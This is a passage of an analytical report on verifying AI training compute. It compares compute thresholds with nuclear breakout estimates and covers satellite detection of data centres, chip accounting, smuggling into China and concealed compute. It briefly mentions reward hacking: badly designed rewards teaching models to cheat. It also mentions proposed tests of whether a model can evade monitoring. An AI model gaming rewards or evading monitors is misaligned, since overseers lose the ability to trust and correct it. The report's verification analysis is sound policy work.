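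Suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a training run at a fixed threshold of T FLOP would match one that takes T × g^t FLOP today. If g were 3, a model trained in two years' time just under California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would match one that needs about 9 × 10^26 FLOP today. The same threshold would then exempt far more capable models.

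GPT-5 shows that a single change of method can have a larger effect. OpenAI released it in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and it performed better on many useful tasks, including coding. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

The explanation lies in how developers divide training between two phases. In pretraining, the long first phase, a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows and increasingly consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever earned a good score. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering.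 Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pretraining needed for the same performance about tenfold. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the test.

Newer figures come from a dispute between the two leading American developers. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree a limit on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied on 4 December by comparing loss with ability, as scored on an internal Anthropic index. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports his numbers in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

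| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning raised the score by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had by far the best loss but scored below both o1 and o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan was using his own company's index to argue against a rival's proposal, and loss is not the same as FLOP. But loss is the direct result of pretraining, so if it predicts ability this poorly, pretraining compute is unlikely to predict it better.

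Counting all training compute, as California does, includes reinforcement learning in the total. At first this made little difference because the new phase was so small. In Epoch AI's illustration, the $2 million spent on reinforcement learning transformed the model but was only 1 per cent of the old budget. The total should reflect this phase better as developers spend more on it. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to become a large part of the total within about a year, and predicted that training runs would then start growing again.

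Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than the legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* also reports his view that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, and that improvement could accelerate as AI does more of the research. He gave no annual rate, but his disclosure is the most recent evidence on algorithmic progress from inside a leading company. It means that a threshold meant for the most powerful models misses some of them. It also casts doubt on a projection, cited by Mondaq, that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

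The training FLOP count doesn't reflect any ability a finished model gains from computing for longer before it answers. Two customers can therefore get different performance from the same model, although its official FLOP count is the same.

Counting only the final run's compute also leaves out the experiments that made the run possible. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, although its final run was smaller, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Inspectors can measure early enrichment work in the material itself, but early AI work becomes knowledge that reduces the compute needed for the final run, so a well-prepared programme can look smaller than a clumsy one. When a small model is trained on synthetic data from a large one, it is also unclear whether the small model's total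 should include the compute used to train the large one.

### What a compute count can still do

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this. Daley describes training compute as a "feasible warning indicator, not capability itself", and expects that governments will have to change what they monitor as the technology changes. Breakout time has similar faults, and negotiators still built a useful agreement on it. Outsiders can estimate training compute before a model exists, which is an advantage over tests that only the developer can run once the model is built.

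A high compute count is much stronger evidence about a developer's aims than a low one. A run of 10^27 FLOP strongly suggests that the developer is attempting something at the frontier, because few would spend so much on anything less, while a run of 10^25 FLOP is only weak evidence that it is not. A low count also becomes weaker evidence each year as methods improve, so an estimate of what a programme can do with its chips needs to include a date.

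In response, Anthropic has recommended a compute threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. It had earlier supported California's 10^26 as a starting point. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. Kaplan would add measures that do not depend on compute, such as tests of finished models, checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the company. He also warns that developers will work around any single measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them further towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

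Lowering a threshold makes the monitor's job harder. A monitor looking for an undeclared 90-day run has to find about 32,000 H100s if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, but about 3,200 if it is 10^25, and many more organisations own 3,200.

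## Estimating nuclear programmes from a distance

A breakout calculation requires a count of the centrifuges. Governments have often had to judge nuclear programmes without the access needed to count them, using photographs, trade records, intercepted messages and defectors' accounts. Scholars have since compared many of these estimates with what the programmes were doing, and they disagree about how accurate the estimates were.

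### Conflicting scorecards

*Misestimation* (2014), by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 or so countries that may have tried to build nuclear weapons. It assessed whether US agencies had overestimated each programme, underestimated it or got it about right. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), already had the main finding, that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. Koch's *Weapons grade*, a 2010 article on Montgomery's research, reported nine overestimates in the 16 cases. The study considered policy, culture, organisations and institutions as causes and mostly blamed policy, because analysts' conclusions tended to follow the line their government had already taken.

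Alexander Bollfrass came to nearly the opposite view after working through American, British and German archives from the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions made between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80 per cent of those he could test were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, which he attributes to learning from early failures.

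Some of the conflict arises because the scholars counted different things. Montgomery and Mount gave each country one verdict, so a single serious error could outweigh years of sound reporting. Bollfrass and Miller scored individual assessments, most of which concerned countries that were not about to build nuclear weapons. If five country-years in a hundred contain a weapons programme, an analyst who always reports "no programme" will miss every programme and still be right 95 per cent of the time.

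Vague or lucky wording also inflates a forecaster's score. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded its first device five years and four months later. The forecast was literally correct, but a minister who relied on it would have been badly surprised. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* also notes that West German intelligence reports on India contained so little analysis that they could hardly be wrong. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, an article for CIA staff, Smith admitted that his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing" when people asked him for the score. The individual cases are more useful than the totals because they show which indicator the observers relied on and where it misled them.

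### When silence is evidence

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, serving in the air force, looked through recent American and British journals for work on nuclear fission and found almost none. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on the subject in 1939, but the leading researchers had since stopped publishing on it. In April he wrote to Stalin to warn that other countries must be working on a bomb in secret. The American government was indeed paying for bomb research by 1942, and American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold their fission papers.

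The silence in the journals was good evidence because physicists had published so much about fission before, but it showed only that a project existed. The Americans did not have a working reactor until December 1942, and Flerov could not have told from the journals whether they were one year from a bomb or ten.

The Allies had more evidence about Germany's programme but judged it less accurately. German chemists had discovered fission, the country still had some of the world's best physicists, and it controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful in some reactors. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project assumed that the Germans were ahead. In 1944 American aircraft flew over Germany with equipment to trap the xenon that reactors give off, and found none. That November the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies, found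 papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had not even built a working reactor.

A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found something had it been there. The xenon flights might well have detected a large reactor making plutonium, but they could have missed a laboratory experiment. The Strasbourg papers were conclusive because the Germans had written them for one another.

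### Setting another country's timetable

American agencies knew that the Soviet Union had a nuclear programme but misjudged when it would produce a bomb. On 1 July 1949 they put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, and Washington found out only when an aircraft over the Pacific collected radioactive debris a few days later. Other predictions had been further off. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, General Groves had predicted that it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" build one.

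Analysts had little direct evidence of Soviet nuclear progress. *Cold War Atomic Intel*, from the CIA's journal, describes how the Soviet Union put its nuclear plants in ten closed cities that did not appear on maps. Analysts therefore based their estimates on the American project's timetable and added time for what they took to be Soviet weaknesses, above all a shortage of uranium ore. The shortage was less severe than they believed, and spies had supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet crash programme took four years from August 1945, not much longer than the American one. Lengthening the leader's timetable to allow for a follower's presumed backwardness is a poor way to estimate the follower's progress, because the follower can skip the leader's false starts.

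Houghton argues in *The Nuclear Spies*, as Jackson recounts in *Book Review Roundtable*, that American intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves ran the whole effort centrally, and failed against the Soviet Union because nobody had the same control. Centralisation may have helped, but access also differed, since Allied troops could enter German laboratories and no American could enter a Soviet one.

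### Looking for the route one would take oneself

In the 1980s Iraq began building electromagnetic separators, the kind Oak Ridge had used at Y-12. The United States had given up the method for large-scale enrichment after the Second World War because it required so much electricity and labour, and had published much of the technology. Western analysts looking for an Iraqi bomb watched for reactors and purchases of centrifuge parts. They considered electromagnetic separation obsolete and did not expect anyone to revive it.

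Iraq's programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. A defector described it, and in June inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks carrying away the huge magnet components. Iraq had one industrial-scale plant partly in operation and another under construction, but was still far from having enough material for a bomb.

The method was inefficient, but it suited Iraq, which had cheap power and could make many of the parts at home without alerting anyone who monitored exports. Analysts had looked for the best route when they needed to identify all the feasible ones. After this failure, the IAEA developed acquisition path analysis, which guards against the mistake by including inefficient routes.

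### Reading intent into capacity

American analysts missed an active Iraqi nuclear programme in 1991, then wrongly reported one in 2002. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US agencies, concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon before the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. A main piece of evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges but specialists at the Department of Energy thought were for artillery rockets. After the invasion, American investigators found that the tubes were for rockets and that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

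Iraq did make the purchases, and it was secretive. Bollfrass points out that Iraq probably misled Washington by keeping its capabilities unclear in order to deter Iran. He also cites the view that American intelligence could not or would not accept that inspections had worked. Because Iraq had deceived inspectors before, their failure to find anything in 2002 looked like the result of further deception.

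Capacity is a weak sign of intent. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, count 31 countries that acquired the means to make bomb material between 1939 and 2012. Only ten of them went on to build a bomb.

Analysts first overestimated India's nuclear progress and later underestimated it. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American agencies put the odds at better than even that India would decide to develop weapons within a few years, and thought it could have about a dozen by 1970. India had none by then, and probably could not deliver a nuclear weapon until around 1990. In 1972 the agencies gave roughly even odds that India would carry out a test in the next several years and call it peaceful. That was a good forecast, but they then paid less attention to India. British and American analysts also assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that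 Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, although Indian officials had said openly that they saw no legal obstacle. India used that plutonium in a test in May 1974, and neither government had any warning. The American post-mortem found that each agency collecting intelligence had assumed that "the other guy was primarily responsible" for finding hard evidence.

After India's nuclear test, analysts overcorrected. By October 1974, American agencies thought India would more likely than not build weapons and might already have started, but India did not decide on an arsenal until 1989.

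In the assessments of India and Argentina that Bollfrass studied, analysts usually described current facilities accurately. They misjudged the governments' intentions far more often, and more information about those intentions did not reliably help. India's leaders were undecided for much of the period, so there was no settled plan to discover.

### Plants that nobody had found

In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a hall of centrifuges at its Yongbyon nuclear site. His hosts said it held 2,000 centrifuges with a total capacity of 8,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. Producing a significant quantity of weapons material, roughly enough for one bomb, takes 5,360 SWU. A hall with that capacity could therefore produce enough for about one and a half bombs a year, if North Korea used it to make weapons material.

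American officials accused North Korea of secret enrichment in 2002, and the CIA thought a plant might be in full operation by the middle of the decade. By 2007, officials had only moderate confidence that the effort continued. In 2010, when Koch wrote about his research, Montgomery considered the original claim dubious and listed North Korea among the overestimates. Pakistan had apparently supplied centrifuge technology, but a few centrifuges did not prove that a developed programme existed. That was a fair reading of the public evidence, but within months Hecker had seen the centrifuge hall. North Korea had equipped it in less than two years, which suggests that its engineers had practised somewhere else first. In 2018 Bollfrass listed North Korea as a country whose ability the United States had underestimated, so a verdict on an estimate can depend on the year in which it is made.

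Satellites had been photographing Yongbyon for decades, but their images could not show what was under the roof, and an enrichment hall can be small. Zhang (2026), who uses satellite images to study Chinese enrichment, estimates the capacity of one small pilot plant near Emeishan at 250,000 SWU a year. The North Korean hall had about 3 per cent of that capacity.

Argentina hid a plant for longer. It began a secret enrichment project at Pilcaniyeu in 1978, and by one account only about a dozen people in the country knew its full extent. Bollfrass found no foreign assessment that mentioned the plant before Argentina's president announced it in November 1983, although the CIA maintained in 1985 that it had known since 1981. A former Argentine official remembered an American embassy attaché asking to inspect the site because of satellite images, and said that the Argentines had camouflaged everything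 before he arrived. If so, the Americans had spotted the building by satellite, but the visit failed to establish its purpose. American analysts still judged correctly that Argentina had little reason to build a bomb. Scoring only their final judgements would therefore credit them for an assessment that omitted the country's most suspicious plant.

There seems to be no public dataset on how long secret plants stay hidden. The closest is Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, which covers 253 enrichment and reprocessing plants. It gives their construction and operating dates and marks those that a government may have built in secret, but its description mentions no dates of discovery. Individual cases give a rough idea:

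- Iraq's separators stayed hidden for most of a decade.
- Pilcaniyeu took three to five years to come to light, depending on whether one believes the CIA's later account.
- Israel's reactor at Dimona, whose purpose the United States struggled to understand, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, was under construction for nearly three years before Washington identified it in late 1960.
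- The North Korean hall was less than two years old when Hecker saw it, but only because North Korea chose to show it.

An average of these would be too short, because a plant that nobody has found has no discovery date to include.

### Whether the known cases are a fair sample

The famous cases are mostly failures, as one would expect. Bollfrass observes that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose mistakes but seldom examine routine correct assessments. Agencies also have reason to keep their successes secret. Baker finds that the IAEA learns of suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence services, which publish little about their methods. In an article about an old success of the US National Security Agency against North Korea, The Washington Times (2016) noted that revealing it could undermine the agency's spying on Iran at the time. The Jerusalem Post has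 reported, from leaked documents, that Israeli agents had been watching several Iranian nuclear sites since 2010, but this became public only after Israel and Iran went to war in 2025.

The record also makes the agencies look better than they are because it omits programmes that nobody noticed, including any that a government abandoned before anyone saw them. South Africa's bombs are in the record because South Africa disclosed them.

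Nobody outside the agencies can say which bias is larger. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2014, after a three-year study, that American abilities to find undeclared facilities or covert operations are "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist" (quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*). The board was arguing for new capabilities, which gave it a motive to stress the gaps, but it had access to secret successes that historians do not.

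### Whether AI will favour the hider or the seeker

AI could make weapons programmes easier or harder to detect. NTI's *Signals in the Noise*, a study of machine learning applied to public data, suggests that it may one day be impossible to hide a weapons programme. Allison and Herzog (2025), however, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect AI models to supply expertise that once required experienced engineers, and 3D printing to make centrifuge parts without conspicuous imports or factories. Companies improve these tools continuously for commercial reasons, whereas governments have tended to upgrade detection only after a crisis.

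Their simulation gives each side an index of capability. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, and concealment can rise no higher than 120. The gap between them sets the chance that others detect a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)), where gap = concealment − detection

The chance falls from 98 per cent when detection leads by 10 points to 12 per cent when concealment leads by 10. Because the drop is so steep, the model's results depend mainly on when concealment overtakes detection.

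Allison and Herzog assume that governments start secret programmes at a rate of one every 20 years (0.05 a year). They compare ordinary detection upgrades (5 points in year three and 4 in year seven) with a "moonshot" (12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six). The moonshot also makes detection more sensitive to the gap between detection and concealment. In some runs, they let the rate of attempts rise up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

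| Concealment doubles every (at first) | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment in detection works very well if concealment improves slowly, but hardly at all if it improves fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the second case governments would do better to restrict the technologies or reduce countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

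They present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and its assumptions determine much of the outcome. The moonshot raises detection to 82, but concealment can reach 120, so concealment will overtake detection if it grows quickly enough. The near-zero risk in the slow case depends on the model's ten-year cutoff. Under the model's formula, concealment would exceed the moonshot's detection level about four months after that cutoff unless governments upgraded again.

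Allison and Herzog support the estimated rate of attempts partly by counting the secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024. They find four, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, but exclude Iraq and North Korea because those programmes began before 1991. The remaining two in 34 years give a rate of about 0.06 a year. The true rate may be higher, because the count omits any programmes that were never discovered.

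In the model, the world has only one chance to detect each attempt, with the odds set when the attempt begins. Iraq worked on its separators for years, and each year of building, buying and recruiting gave others another chance to notice. If AI shortened this kind of work, it would help a country hide its programme in a way that the simulation does not include.

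## Locating AI computing capacity, declared and undeclared

Outsiders can map much of the world's AI computing capacity without any declaration from its owners. Most owners of AI data centres don't hide them, unlike the owners of the secret nuclear plants that analysts have often had to look for. They apply for permits, tell investors their plans, and put up large buildings that anyone can see in satellite images. It is harder to estimate how much capacity is missing from the map and what a secret programme could do with it.

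Researchers can locate AI computing capacity by finding data centres and estimating how many chips each one holds, or by starting from the number of chips made and tracing them to their owners. Comparing the two totals shows how much capacity nobody has located.

### From cooling fans to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group builds its public database of AI data centres. A search usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a planning document. The New York Times, for instance, alerted the researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large cleared area, and recognised buildings of the same design as those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

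An AI data centre differs from a warehouse or factory in having large cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators and a substation nearby. The cooling equipment has to be outside because the chips produce so much heat. American operators need air-quality permits for diesel generators, which usually list the number and capacity of the machines. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but the largest sites increasingly have less.

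The researchers then use the cooling equipment to estimate IT power, the electricity that the chips and other computing equipment can draw:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. For seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two 5.5-metre fans, the estimate was 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW.

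According to manufacturers' specifications, a site's true cooling capacity could be between half and twice Epoch AI's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it could compare its model's results with other evidence, they fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value, but it had tuned the model on some of that evidence, so the range probably understates the model's error. The group also estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

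The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

The overhead for recent Nvidia servers is about 1.74. If the owner has not said which chips it uses, Epoch AI assumes they are the types the owner was acquiring about three months earlier. Epoch AI then converts the total to H100-equivalents, based on speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit, twice its 16-bit speed.

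The cooling model is fitted to conventional equipment, so it may misjudge the heat released by data centres with other designs. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that cools its servers without central chillers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method lacks detail on how to read the images, so other analysts may struggle to reproduce the results.

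### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the site building by building.

| Date | Evidence | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Vapour over Building 1; none over Building 4, which still has a crane above it | 42 MW | 19,000 |
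| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, with fans turning and cars parked in front | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, with fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Official notice of Building 2's completion, plus three months to install servers | 216 MW | 104,000 |

A still satellite image can show that a cooling fan is turning, because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and moving blades leave coloured traces. This is good evidence that the cooling system is on, but weaker evidence that the building is full of working chips.

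Other measurements give similar figures for power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's estimates of 286 MW for the cooling capacity of the first four buildings, 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. Epoch AI estimated how much of the capacity was in use by assuming that about 76 per cent of the racks were occupied, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone. If Huawei had filled every rack, the three buildings working in August would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

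The type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI believes that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, about 105,000 of one model and 8,000 of an older one. Each H100-equivalent there needs about 2.1 kilowatts, compared with about 0.85 at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre by compute, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW. An analyst who measured Horinger's power correctly but assumed chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would have estimated its capacity at 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch AI's figure. With the Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

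El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports that Horinger's authorities count 62 data centre projects in the zone, at various stages, and say that 150,000 petaflops of computing power is already installed (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). Epoch AI estimates 160,000 petaflops for Huawei's buildings alone, but the two figures may count different operations. If the official total is in 16-bit arithmetic, Huawei's share of it would be about 80,000 petaflops, or a little over half. Declared capacity is nearly impossible to verify when the declaration does not state which operations it counts.

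### How much of the world's capacity is on the map

Epoch AI's database covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity when it launched in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) says that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide.

Coverage has since tripled. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 46 per cent of global AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably not hidden. The researchers have concentrated on large sites and on the United States, and smaller data centres could together account for much of the remaining capacity.

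Chip accounting covers more of the total but gives less detail. Because a handful of companies make nearly all the chips, analysts can use sales figures to estimate how many exist, then subtract those that known buyers own. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78 per cent) to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

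The "chips" in these figures appear to be H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* treats 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5 per cent of the total. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Any error in the known holdings also changes the remainder, which is the part that matters to someone looking for hidden chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract the chips of Oracle, an American cloud company, from its "Other" category, which inflated that category by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That is as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing in total.

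China's total is less certain still. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad. He reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. His colleague Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, started from the work that the chips do:

1. Chinese AI services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously.
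2. At 55 per cent utilisation, that takes 431,000.
3. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. If only 20 per cent of all China's chips are at work at any moment, the country has 2.8 million.

The agreement is striking because the two men did not compare notes until they had finished. But the last step divides by 20 per cent, which multiplies the answer by five. Corvino's range for that figure is 10 to 30 per cent, so the answer could be anywhere from 1.9 million to 5.6 million. The calculation may also allow for idle chips twice, in steps 2 and 4. Zakaria says the answer cannot be known within a tight range.

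### How small a site can outsiders find?

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and stands out more than a smaller data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that it would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but would need a type of cooling plant that buildings of this size rarely have. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

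| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What outsiders can see if nobody hides it | Data centres at least this large worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes from software that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. With only four small sites, a program that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the sample contained, and without that number the software's perfect score on them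 means little. If there were ten, a program that missed a quarter of large sites would still have about a 6 per cent chance of finding them all. The two also warn that one open-source study can show that detection is possible at a given size, but not the smallest size an intelligence agency could detect.

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the owner is, nobody can rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Their conclusion is a judgement, since nobody has published a detection rate for deliberately hidden AI data centres. Electricity records help somewhat, but they require the power company's cooperation, and other steady users of electricity, such as cryptocurrency mines, look similar. The United States alone has at least 137 of these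 mines.

A site with 10,000 H100s, which is at the limit of detection, could complete a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, or one of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so a site of this size is large enough to matter. To get the same result, a secret programme would still need Anthropic's methods and more compute for experiments before the training run.

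### Chips smuggled into China

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how many chips can move undetected. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's.

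Epoch AI reached it by two routes. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half the alleged chips arrived and investigators detected 25 per cent of all smuggling, the total would be 560,000, close to the median of 530,000 in Epoch AI's fuller model. The total would be 1.4 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and 175,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch AI considers all of these rates plausible. It based its central value of 25 per cent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because there is no direct evidence for chips.

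Two cases account for nine-tenths of the chips allegedly diverted. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations in the count have not yet been proved in court.

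The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, giving a median of 700,000 with an even wider range. Epoch AI took much of this model from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 also builds on that work, so agreement among the three estimates is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

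Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though it does not show which servers were involved. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), which draws on Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, concludes that restricted chips are still reaching China.

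The estimate of 660,000 shows how many chips can escape one government's export controls, but not how much computing capacity can be hidden from a search. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and many of them may be in data centres that satellites have already photographed.

### Insiders

Much of what outsiders know about chip smuggling came from people in the trade. Dealers advertise because they need customers, and some of them talk to the press. In 2024 reporters from The Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. When investigators catch a repeat smuggler, they may also learn about earlier shipments that nobody noticed at the time.

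An AI programme that sells nothing has less reason to talk to strangers, but it still needs builders, engineers and researchers. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would protect whistleblowers, against six that would use satellites. Neither method works as well for small sites. A simple model shows why human sources become scarce. If each person who understands the project has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

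1 − 0.99^(number of people)

This is 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. The 1 per cent is invented, and the true figure could be far lower in a country that punishes informers harshly. Far fewer people may also understand a project than work on it, as was reportedly the case at Argentina's secret Pilcaniyeu plant.

### What a hidden share could do

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has estimated how much AI compute China could hide if it signed an agreement with the United States and intended to cheat. The estimate is part of *Plan A*, the group's July 2026 scenario in which the two countries trace their existing chips through suppliers' sales records and move them to inspected sites. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China's diversion and the United States' execution of the plan are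 competent. The group's 80 per cent range for what China could obtain without leaving unambiguous evidence is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts the share the two countries could trace at 98.5 per cent, which corresponds to the pessimistic end of that range.

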